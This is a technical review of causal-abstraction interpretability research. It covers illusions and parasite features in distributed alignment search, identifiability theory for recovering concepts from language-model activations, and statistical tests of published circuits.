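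A semantic program is still a hypothesis, since it names a variable and specifies how that variable determines the answer. It leaves out how the network gets the variable's value from the question. This omission saves the researcher a lot of work for multiple-choice questions but little for addition. To study whether a model carries a one, the researcher has to solve the problem anyway to list which sums involve a carry and which don't.

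With the same data and amount of training, the method performed about as well as DAS on a standard benchmark. It did worse on RAVEL, a test of facts about entities, where the model's own probabilities were too spread out to be good targets. The method can also learn to set a variable without a source input. In Gemma-2-2B, this produced the requested answer 94.8 percent of the time when the variable was the position of an option, but only 63.7 percent of the time when it was the carry, where chance is 50 percent.

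Training a subspace on the model's own answers instead of the correct ones matters most when the model is wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on science questions, of which Gemma-2-2B answered about 80 percent correctly. In 111 test pairs, the model had answered the source question wrongly. Swapping the subspace trained on the model's probabilities transferred its wrong answer in 85.9 percent of these pairs, compared with 72.1 percent for a subspace trained on the correct answers. When the swaps were scored on correct answers instead, the subspace trained on correct answers did slightly better, with 71.5 percent against 70.0. Each subspace did better on the measure closer to its training target, but a researcher who wants to know what the model represents should prefer the one trained on the model's probabilities.

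## What a successful learned alignment proves

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction or subspace of an activation until swapping it between inputs gives the outputs that a high-level model predicts. Successful training shows that this swap can control the output. But the network may not use that subspace for the proposed variable, and four papers since 2023 describe other reasons a swap can work.

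### Combining a disconnected direction with a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, start with a network whose three hidden neurons copy an input $x$ to the output:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The third neuron carries the signal. The first neuron varies with the input but is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second neuron could change the output but is dormant, because it is 0 on every input.

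Take $x=1$ as the base input and $x=5$ as the source input, which give activations $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$. Swapping either of the first two neurons, or both, leaves the output at 1. Now swap only the part of the activation along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, the direction halfway between those two neurons. The activations differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along $v$, so the new activation is

$$(1,0,1) + \tfrac{4}{\sqrt2}\,v = (3,2,1).$$

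The output is now $2\cdot2+1=5$, as on the source input. The difference in the disconnected neuron has pushed the dormant neuron to a value it never has on real inputs. DAS would give this direction a perfect score, even though it leaves out the neuron that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and the name movers in layers 9 and 10 use this signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find a single direction for the position signal among this MLP's 3,072 neurons, then did the same in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much of the logit difference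 each swap removed. A value above 100 percent means that the model favours the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers swapped | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, but swapping only a single direction within it removed almost half the logit difference. Removing the part of that direction that cannot influence the MLP's output eliminated most of this effect. The MLP converts 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the activation's dimensions have no effect on the output. The direction in the residual stream, however, remained effective without the part that the name movers' queries don't read.

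The MLP result came from test prompts with new names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting to the training prompts does not explain it. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. They therefore expect such directions in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

They found the same pattern in factual recall, where intervening on a learned direction could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from "Paris" to "Rome". They also showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the weight edits that Meng and colleagues use to change a fact are nearly equivalent to interventions on a single direction. This would explain why Peter Hase and colleagues found that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

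Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and other developers of DAS replied in 2024. According to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), they argued that a network's real representation of a variable may lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, so a learned direction is not wrong just because it includes some of them. This is correct. If a network stored $x$ as $(x,x)$ and read only the second neuron, the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ would be half disconnected but still be where the network stores $x$. In that case, however, removing the disconnected half would leave the effect intact, whereas removing it in the layer 8 MLP eliminated most of the effect.

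The reply is stronger against the three-neuron example. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that after a suitable rotation of the hidden layer, $v$ plays the role of the third neuron, so it is arbitrary to call one of them real and the other illusory. In their argument about GPT-2, they assume that MLP layers and attention heads are natural units. Without that assumption, the MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the signal and cancel each other out. They consider this unlikely, partly because the direction also appears with random weights. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version of their paper published in 2024.

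They recommend running DAS on the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the swap at that position, and confirming the result with other experiments. Comparing the learned direction with the whole activation would also have exposed the problem in the MLP.

### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS normally learns a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows more complicated alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, as far as interchange interventions can tell. The proof assumes that

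- the possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do;
- different inputs give different activations in every layer;
- every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.

The proof uses a lookup table as the map. Suppose a network adds three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $S=a+b$. Because each input produces a different activation, the map can translate the activation for $(1,2,3)$ into the pair [3, "1,2,3"] and the activation for $(4,5,6)$ into [9, "4,5,6"]. Each pair contains $S$ and a label for the input.

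Swapping $S$ gives [9, "1,2,3"], a pair that no input produces. The map can therefore translate this pair back into any unused activation. The proof uses one that makes the later layers output 12, as the hypothesis predicts, and does the same for every other combination. The score is then perfect even if the network never computes $a+b$. For algorithms with several variables, the proof repeats this layer by layer, with the spare neurons preserving information about earlier variables.

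Requiring the match to hold under interventions was supposed to answer Putnam's argument about the rock, but the theorem shows that this requirement is not enough if the map used for matching can be arbitrarily complicated. A linear map cannot act as a general lookup table, because its values on a limited number of activations determine its values on all the others.

Sutter and colleagues also trained invertible neural networks as nonlinear maps. On the equality task from the original DAS study, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with linear maps was much lower in the third layer than in the first. Nonlinear maps scored nearly 100 percent in every layer, so IIA no longer gave evidence about where the network stores the variable. They scored over 80 percent even in a network with random weights.

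The results for language models were more extreme. The team tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task, using a high-level variable that records which of the two names the prompt repeats. With a nonlinear map, randomly initialized models of every size reached an IIA of 100 percent, although none of them could do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100 percent throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

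Training does not always find the map that the theorem guarantees. For the hypothesis that the equality network stores the first object itself, IIA stayed at about 50 percent, which is chance, even with nonlinear maps. On the indirect-object task, IIA was low when the training and test prompts shared no names. A held-out test can therefore expose a memorized lookup table if the test inputs differ enough from the training inputs.

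Restricting the map to rotations avoids the triviality result, but a researcher who allows only rotations could miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and recommend choosing case by case. Random networks are a useful baseline for that choice, because if a type of map scores equally well before and after training, the score is not evidence of anything the network learned.

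### A part with more effect than the whole

Even a single learned direction can have an implausibly large effect. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median score for DAS is two to three times the score for swapping the whole activation. In Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, the explanation starts from a simple decomposition. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output measure halfway between them. To a first approximation, swapping the part along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the output by

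$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

For a complete set of perpendicular directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, these effects add up to the effect of swapping everything:

$$\sum_i e(d_i) = w\cdot\Delta.$$

Swapping a part can therefore change the output more than swapping the whole only if the remaining parts push the output the other way. In the three-neuron network, swapping along $v$ raises the output by 4, and swapping along $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ lowers it by 4. Swapping the first two neurons together combines these effects and leaves the output unchanged.

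Tanyel and Ayvaz give another example with $\Delta=(1,0)$ and $w=(1,1)$. The inputs differ only in the first coordinate, and swapping the whole activation changes the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ changes it by 1.207, and swapping along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. The first effect exceeds 1 because the partial swap also moves the second coordinate by 0.354, even though the inputs don't differ there. If $w$ is $(0,1)$ instead, swapping the whole activation has no effect, but swapping along the halfway direction changes the output by 0.5, which reproduces the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues.

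If $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$, the largest possible effect of one direction, relative to the whole, is

$$\frac12\left(1+\frac1{\cos\theta}\right).$$

DAS usually trains with a cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the source answer becomes more probable. Training therefore favours directions with larger effects, including directions that have a larger effect when patched than the whole activation does.

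Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started with the last residual stream vector. The model computes the logits from this vector, so swapping all of it must have the same effect as changing the whole prompt. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than changing the prompt in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median for each model was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, and the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 for that angle.

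They then trained from the same starting directions with a different objective, the squared difference between the effect of the swap and the effect of changing the prompt. The median effect of the swap was then within 3.0 percent of the effect of changing the prompt. This is strong evidence that the excess comes from the training objective.

Another possible explanation is that the prompts differ in a second feature that pushes the output the other way. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, for example, the subject changes from one noun to another as well as from singular to plural. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment with prompts that differed only in number, and the excess remained in all 84 cases. It also usually appeared on held-out prompts, but it often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction.

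DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models. In one movie review, swapping the whole activation at a verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced 9 percent of the effect of changing the prompt, while swapping only the learned direction produced 86 percent. Much of DAS's excess effect over whole-activation swaps arises because the learned direction can make the last word attend more to the patched position. Holding attention weights fixed removed 58 percent of the total excess across the six models.

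The reporting check they propose compares each learned effect with whole-activation patching, and their software library OwnEffect computes the values. At a single location, the comparison works as follows:

1. Measure the effect of the learned direction and of the whole activation. Since some locations matter only in combination, also measure how much the whole activation adds when another region of the sentence is patched too, and use the training pairs to choose the context where it adds most.
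2. If the whole activation has a clear positive effect on the test pairs, report the learned effect as a multiple of it.
3. If it does not, but the learned direction has a clear and significantly larger effect, label the location "off-route". The intervention works there, but the network's own signal shows no sign of doing so.

The comparison needs care when a hypothesis has several variables, because swapping the correct part of an activation can have more effect than swapping the whole. Take an inference task where "not" reverses the relation between two nouns, and suppose the source input has the opposite relation and an extra "not". Swapping the whole activation should leave the answer unchanged, because the two reversals cancel, but swapping only the relation should change it. Tanyel and Ayvaz avoid this problem by using tasks where the predicted answer after a swap is always the source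 input's answer.

Matching the effect of the whole activation does not prove that a direction is right either. In the simplest version of their theory, swapping along $\Delta$ or along $w$ has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole activation, even when the two directions are nearly perpendicular. By their standard, the effect of the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the residual stream is also inflated, since it removed 140.7 percent of the logit difference, compared with 123.6 percent for the whole activation. That direction may still carry the position signal, but its larger effect is not evidence that it isolates the signal better.

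### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter et al.) shows how a learned map can connect two real but unrelated features. English verbs agree with their subjects in number, so a competent model predicts "is" after both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". The false hypothesis in the paper's example is that a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine one takes "are".

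Adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections doesn't change a model's behavior. A learned direction can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls verb number, and swapping activations along that learned direction can change "is" to "are". Sutter and colleagues call the combination a parasite feature. It needs a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, and a steering direction, which changes the output. Unlike in the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe, later layers may use the discriminative direction for something else, and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs.

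A more flexible map makes this easier. With a rotation, the swap reads the difference between two inputs along one direction and writes it back along the same direction. An invertible linear map can read along $r$ and write along a different vector $u$, provided $r\cdot u=1$:

$$h' = h_b + \big(r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,u.$$

Suppose the first coordinate is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", the second is −2 for both, and the model outputs "are" when the second coordinate is positive and "is" otherwise. Swapping the component along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ from "woman" into "man" gives $(0,-1)$, so the model still outputs "is". Reading along $r=(1,0)$ and writing along $u=(1,3)$ gives $(1,4)$, so the output becomes "are". A rotation could also change the output to "are" if the two words were further apart, for example with first coordinates of −4 and 4. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map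 exists whenever the two groups are far enough apart relative to the variation within them, and that a suitable rotation exists under stricter conditions.

Their experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, with an extra linear transformation of two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, these maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number on held-out sentences, and they had a larger effect than rotations did. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did just as well. At the best layer, either type of map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 12. Restricting the map to rotations therefore doesn't reliably prevent parasite features.

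The second experiment tests a hypothesis from an interpretability benchmark that is plausible, unlike the idea that gender controls verb number. When a model adds 27 and 64, it might store whether to carry a one. If so, replacing that stored value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers using rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99 percent of these sums right. The more flexible maps succeeded, most clearly in layer 20.

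Three further tests suggest that this success is spurious:

- Within the learned plane, ordinary prompts separate along one diagonal, while moving along the other diagonal changes the answer by 10. For genuine agreement between subject and verb, the prompts already lie in the regions that produce their own verb forms.
- Removing the plane lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, and removing random planes left it at about 99.1.
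- Sutter and colleagues could train the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 percent accuracy.

The last test is the most convincing, because we would not expect a carry to change a sum by 7. The ablation is weaker evidence, since other components may compensate for the missing plane. None of these tests rules out a carry variable, which Llama might store nonlinearly. "Parasite" lacks a complete definition, because Sutter and colleagues give sufficient conditions for two directions to be causally independent but no general criterion.

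Testing on held-out prompts would not have exposed the problem. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a map so that a review's topic (food or entertainment) controlled whether Llama called its sentiment positive or negative. With nouns and adjectives absent from the training data, swaps between topics still multiplied the odds of the intended label by 37 on average. An untrained network would probably be a poor baseline too, because a parasite feature can use directions the model learned for other purposes.

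Comparing with the whole activation should work for the gender example, since copying everything from "woman" into the "man" sentence should leave the verb singular. This comparison is less useful for the carry, because the source problem's own answer is 29 and the prediction is 81. The better control for the carry is to train the same kind of map on a hypothesis known to be false, such as a carry that adds 7, and check whether that map scores just as well.

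## Recovering hidden causal variables uniquely

Many other directions may pass every swap test that a given direction passes. Causal representation learning studies how to recover the hidden variables assumed to generate observed data, and when the evidence fits only one set of them. For example, an object's position, color and lighting determine the pixels of a photograph, and the task is to infer those variables from the pixels.

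A model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters give the same distribution of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe a model that is not identifiable. A program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then prints "heads" if the number is at least zero and "tails" otherwise. We can learn only the ratio $\mu/\sigma$ from the results, however many we record. For example, a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same probability of heads as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4.

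### Why independence is not enough

A natural idea is to look for hidden variables that are statistically independent. Suppose $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$t_1 = \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad t_2 = \frac{s_2-s_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

The joint density of $s_1$ and $s_2$ is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves that distance, so the mixtures $t_1$ and $t_2$ are also independent standard normal variables. If $s_1$ were an object's brightness and $s_2$ its size, we could not determine from any amount of data whether the original variables were brightness and size or the two mixtures.

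Other distributions don't have this symmetry. Suppose $s_1$ and $s_2$ are fair coin flips with values 1 and −1. If $t_1$ is 0, then $t_2$ must be $\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$, and otherwise $t_2$ must be 0. The mixtures are dependent, so we can rule them out. Independent component analysis uses this dependence to separate linear mixtures of non-Gaussian variables, up to their order and scale. Neuroscientists use it to separate sources of brain activity.

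If the mixing can be nonlinear, even this fails. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that there are then always many solutions with independent variables. For example, height and weight are correlated, but height is independent of a person's weight percentile among people of the same height, and together these two variables determine the original data. The same is true of weight and a person's height percentile among people of the same weight, so independence gives no reason to prefer either pair.

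*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result for methods that try to give each hidden variable its own coordinate. For any two or more independent hidden variables with a density, infinitely many transformations make every new variable depend on all the old ones while leaving the distribution unchanged. A method that uses only the data can't distinguish the original variables from the transformed ones, so it must get at least one of the two sets wrong. It can succeed only with further assumptions about both the model and the data.

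They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods. They found that the random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify good models without knowing the true variables.

### A theorem with paired examples

In *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues proposed using information missing from a single unchanging dataset, such as interventions and changes between environments. They suggested that such changes usually affect only a few causal mechanisms at a time. The variables a method can recover then depend on which changes its data include. This approach also removes the need for the variables to be independent, which is often the wrong requirement. Forks and knives tend to appear together, but we would still want to represent them separately.

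Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, applied this approach to language models, building on a proof by Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues. Their data are pairs of texts that differ in some unknown set of concepts. Let $c$ be the vector of concepts behind a text and $z$ the model's activation at its last token. Write $\delta^c$ and $\delta^z$ for the differences within a pair, and let $V$ be the set of concepts that change in at least some pairs. The theorem assumes that

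- activations are linear in the concepts, so $z = Ac$ for some matrix $A$;
- the columns of $A$ for the concepts in $V$ are linearly independent;
- the concept changes span all $|V|$ dimensions;
- for any two concepts in $V$, some pairs change the first but not the second;
- among pairs that change the same concepts, the sizes of the changes have a continuous joint distribution.

The researcher then trains an encoder $r$, which turns $\delta^z$ into $|V|$ numbers, and a decoder $q$, which turns them back. Both are linear apart from constant offsets. Training solves

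$$\min_{r,q}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\delta^z - q(r(\delta^z))\big\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\|r(\delta^z)\|_0 \le \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta^c_V\|_0,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. The constraint allows the encoder to report no more changes, on average, than really occurred. Every exact solution then satisfies

$$r(\delta^z) = P D\,\delta^c_V,$$

where $D$ rescales each concept change by a nonzero factor and $P$ reorders them. Each learned number therefore tracks exactly one concept, though nobody knows in advance which one, on what scale or with which sign. The corresponding column of the decoder is a direction that changes that concept alone.

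The limit on nonzero entries per pair rules out rotations. Suppose half the pairs change only sentiment and half change only topic. The true description has one nonzero entry per pair, so the limit is one. After a 45-degree rotation, every change has two nonzero entries, which breaks the limit. But if sentiment and topic always changed together, the limit would be two and would rule out nothing. Pairs can differ in more than one concept, though. With three concepts, it is enough if every combination of two changes in some of the pairs.

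The last assumption rules out coincidences that would make the wrong description sparser. Suppose 80 percent of pairs change both sentiment and topic by exactly 1 in either direction, and the rest change just one of them. The true description then averages 1.8 nonzero entries per pair, while the rotated one averages 1.2 because it turns a change of $(1,1)$ into $(\sqrt2,0)$. Concepts with just two values, such as whether a text is in English or French, do not meet this assumption as stated, but Lachapelle and colleagues give a weaker, more technical condition that is also sufficient.

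### What this offers interpretability

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that sparse autoencoders with different feature dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so a low training loss doesn't show that a given feature is the only candidate. A theorem like the one above gives conditions under which a feature is the only candidate. It also predicts that a direction learned from pairs where sentiment and topic always change together may mix the two.

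How much uniqueness a researcher needs depends on the purpose. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, any invertible linear transformation of the features is enough for a binary classifier. Steering requires the right subspace for each concept, and editing a model's knowledge requires the individual features.

The theorem does not cover sparse autoencoders as researchers normally use them. Unlike most models in causal representation learning, their dictionaries have many more features than the activation has dimensions. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) leaves this case to future research. Older theorems cover such large dictionaries, but they require the features' directions to be nearly uncorrelated. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues doubt that this holds for concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness. Their method avoids the problem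 by studying differences, so only the concepts that change must fit into the available dimensions.

Uniqueness also does not show that the model uses a feature, because a neuron with no outgoing connections could meet every condition of the theorem.

### Tests on language models

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, try to recover only the concepts a researcher cares about. They treat a concept as a direction $a$ in a hidden space, so that the hidden vectors $Z$ of all images with the same redness $b$ satisfy $\langle a, Z\rangle = b$. The researcher needs a general dataset and several filtered ones, such as images of dark red objects. The filtering can be imprecise, but the theorem assumes that its errors are Gaussian. If the datasets vary enough, $n+2$ of them typically suffice to recover $n$ concepts, up to order, scale and a constant shift.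 Recovering five concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions would then take seven datasets, while most earlier theorems would require about 1,000.

The method worked well on simulated data with two to four concepts. In the language-model experiment, Rajendran and colleagues instead assumed that LLaMA, a model with seven billion parameters, already represents truth linearly, and used their theory to design a new way of steering it. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 25.7 to 29.5 percent, compared with 28.8 percent for the best existing steering method. The new method also changed the model's predictions more, with a KL divergence of 0.41 against 0.27. They present this as a proof of concept, and it is not evidence that their theorem's conditions hold in LLaMA.

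Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested sparse shift autoencoders more directly. They trained the autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B and measured how well the learned features correlated with known concepts, where a correlation of 1 is a perfect match. The table compares sparse shift autoencoders with linear probes and with GemmaScope, a public collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
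|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The new method has a large advantage on the correlated concepts, the kind of case the theory is meant to handle. On the four realistic datasets its lead over GemmaScope is small, and on the biographies the standard deviation between runs (0.21) is larger than the lead. Probes do better on all four, but they require labels.

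A direction from English to French learned on words for occupations also worked on words for household objects, where ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. But when the researchers gave the encoder more dimensions than there were varying concepts, the match with the true concepts fell substantially while steering improved, which complicates the claim that identifiability explains good steering.

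### Discovering an abstraction without a hypothesis

In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (June 2026), Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar try to learn a high-level model from a network's activations instead of testing a proposed one. They assume that low-level variables, such as neurons, influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. An arrow from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ then means that $i$ affects some factor that affects $j$.

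They prove that if this is true, the model over the factors is a uniform transformation of the low-level model, one of the stricter relations that Beckers and Halpern defined. To recover the factors, they add the anchor assumption that every factor has at least one neuron that affects no other factor and at least one that no other factor affects. A neuron that feeds into only one factor influences exactly the neurons that the factor influences. If the low-level graph is known, the connections are then unique up to the order of the factors.

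Learning that graph from data requires causal faithfulness, no hidden common causes, and at least two neurons feeding into each factor. Even then, the data determine each factor only up to a reversible transformation of its values. If each factor is a linear function of the neurons that feed into it, only its scale and offset remain unknown.

In six simulated settings that met the assumptions, the learned factors had average correlations of 0.73 to 0.93 with the true factors. Randomly rotated factors averaged 0.58 to 0.70, so the lower results are only a modest improvement over random rotation.

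The only test on trained networks used five small networks that decide whether a number below a million is divisible by 6. Saulus and colleagues looked for three factors among 96 neurons. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number was even. On a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships, the match was 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility by 3, compared with at most 0.14 for irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7.

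The method therefore found something relevant, but evenness depends only on the last digit of the input, and divisibility by 6 is the network's output. Divisibility by 3 takes real computation, and it had the weakest match of the three. The networks may also solve the task another way, and the researchers did not intervene on the factors to find out. Their theory also requires knowing the number of factors in advance.

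### Why few interpretability researchers use these results

The evidence on uptake is indirect. In 2026, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cited six papers that had begun to work out conditions for identifying concepts in language models. Most of the 50 interpretability papers they reviewed did not explicitly state which causal quantity they were estimating, though researchers must specify that quantity before they can ask whether the data determine it. Saulus and colleagues also observe that most applications of causal abstraction still test a model proposed by an expert.

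The assumptions are hard to check. To confirm that any two concepts sometimes change separately, a researcher needs to know what the concepts are, which is what the method is supposed to discover. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) describes a related problem. Suppose someone claims that $A$ causes $B$, and predicts that setting $B$ to 5 will leave $A$ unchanged. A colleague tries it, and $A$ changes. The first person replies that the colleague must have intervened on $A$ as well. If only actions that leave $A$ alone count as interventions on $B$, no experiment can refute the claim. Overwriting an activation is an unambiguous intervention, but a researcher who rewrites a review to change "only its sentiment" can blame a failed prediction on having changed something else too.

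It is also unclear what the true variables would be. An object in a simulated image has a known position and color, but nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues respond by making uniqueness relative to the available experiments. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetized, which look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. This is a reasonable way to keep the theory, but it weakens the conclusion, because a feature that is the only one compatible with one set of experiments can turn out to be a mixture under another.

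Many researchers judge a method by whether it works. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued that researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for their ultimate goal and judge progress by performance on them. By that standard, identifiability has not yet shown much benefit. Locatello and colleagues found no evidence that better-separated variables reduced the number of examples needed to learn later tasks. Hyvärinen and colleagues, who developed much of the theory, acknowledge that nobody has conclusively shown its practical value in the nonlinear case. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail on the real one, and they cite probes on sparse autoencoder features that failed when the data changed.

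The uniqueness guarantees are only as certain as their assumptions. The theorems also describe exact solutions with unlimited data, while real training uses finite data and approximates the constraint. No test so far justifies using these theorems to claim that a feature in a large language model is unique. But the assumptions are still useful as a list of things to check. For example, someone training on pairs of product reviews can check whether sentiment ever changes without topic, and collect more pairs if it doesn't. Researchers can only do this for concepts they have thought of. If an unnoticed concept always changes along with sentiment, the learned direction may mix the two, and this won't show up in the training loss.

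## Evidence on whether localization claims became more rigorous

Uniqueness is only one of the things a reader might want from a localization claim. Five tests together cover most of what "rigorous" could mean here:

- **A stated quantity:** a reader can tell exactly what the researcher measured, and over which inputs and interventions.
- **A hypothesis that can fail:** some possible result would have counted against the claim.
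- **A unique answer:** no rival explanation fits the evidence equally well.
- **A measure of uncertainty:** the researcher reports how much the result could owe to chance.
- **Predictive value:** the claim correctly predicts something outside the experiment that produced it.

The natural comparison is with ablation as Michel, Morcos and their colleagues practised it before 2020.

### A stated quantity

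Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sets a strict standard for the first test by writing every score as an average,

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(x,i)\sim D\times\Pi}\big[Y(x,i)\big],$$

where $D$ is a distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ is a distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1.

An experiment on handwritten digits shows why $\Pi$ matters. Asiaee simplified a network by keeping only the 256 units in a hidden layer of 512 whose activations varied most. In both the original and the simplified network, Asiaee then gave each of these units, with probability $p$, the value it has on another image, and checked whether the two networks still named the same digit. They agreed 99.0 percent of the time with $p=0.1$ and 68.9 percent with $p=0.5$, so either figure alone is an incomplete report of the simplified network's fidelity.

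The word "faithfulness" has a similar problem. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, observe that some researchers use it for how well a circuit performs the task, and others for how closely the circuit matches the model, including parts that hurt performance. They start from

$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference for the circuit $C$, the full network $N$, or the network with everything ablated, $\varnothing$. They calculate $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the network's edges to all of them, and plot it against size. The area under this curve measures performance. The area between the curve and the line $f=1$ measures distance from the model. If leaving out the negative name movers raises $f$ to 1.2, the circuit looks better on the first measure and worse on the second.

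Ad hoc ablation studies could have met this standard, since researchers can specify an average without Pearl's notation. The two teams that disagreed about single units in image classifiers had each said whether they scored performance overall or by class. Causal theory made it easier to see that such choices define the question, but it has not settled which choices to make. A circuit's score still depends heavily on what replaces the ablated activations.

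### Published circuits under test

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher about half the time. The test allows anything from 40 to 60 percent.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the score of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
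- **Minimality:** every edge should matter. To learn what a useless edge looks like, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing an edge from them. A real edge should have a clearly larger effect.

These tests covered six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled with Tracr, so the true circuit is known. Researchers had found the other four by hand.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
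|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the later-year circuit with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model.

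The equivalence test measures closeness poorly. A circuit that always recovered 99 percent of the model's logit difference would fail because the model's difference would be larger every time, while a circuit that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant departure, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often it would miss one. The minimality results are easier to interpret because removing the edges confirmed them.

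All four hand-found circuits look good by the older standard. Shi and colleagues found that removing each circuit did more damage than removing an equally large random set of edges from the rest of the network. An ad hoc ablation study would probably have ended there, without revealing that half the edges in one of the circuits were unnecessary.

### Comparing methods
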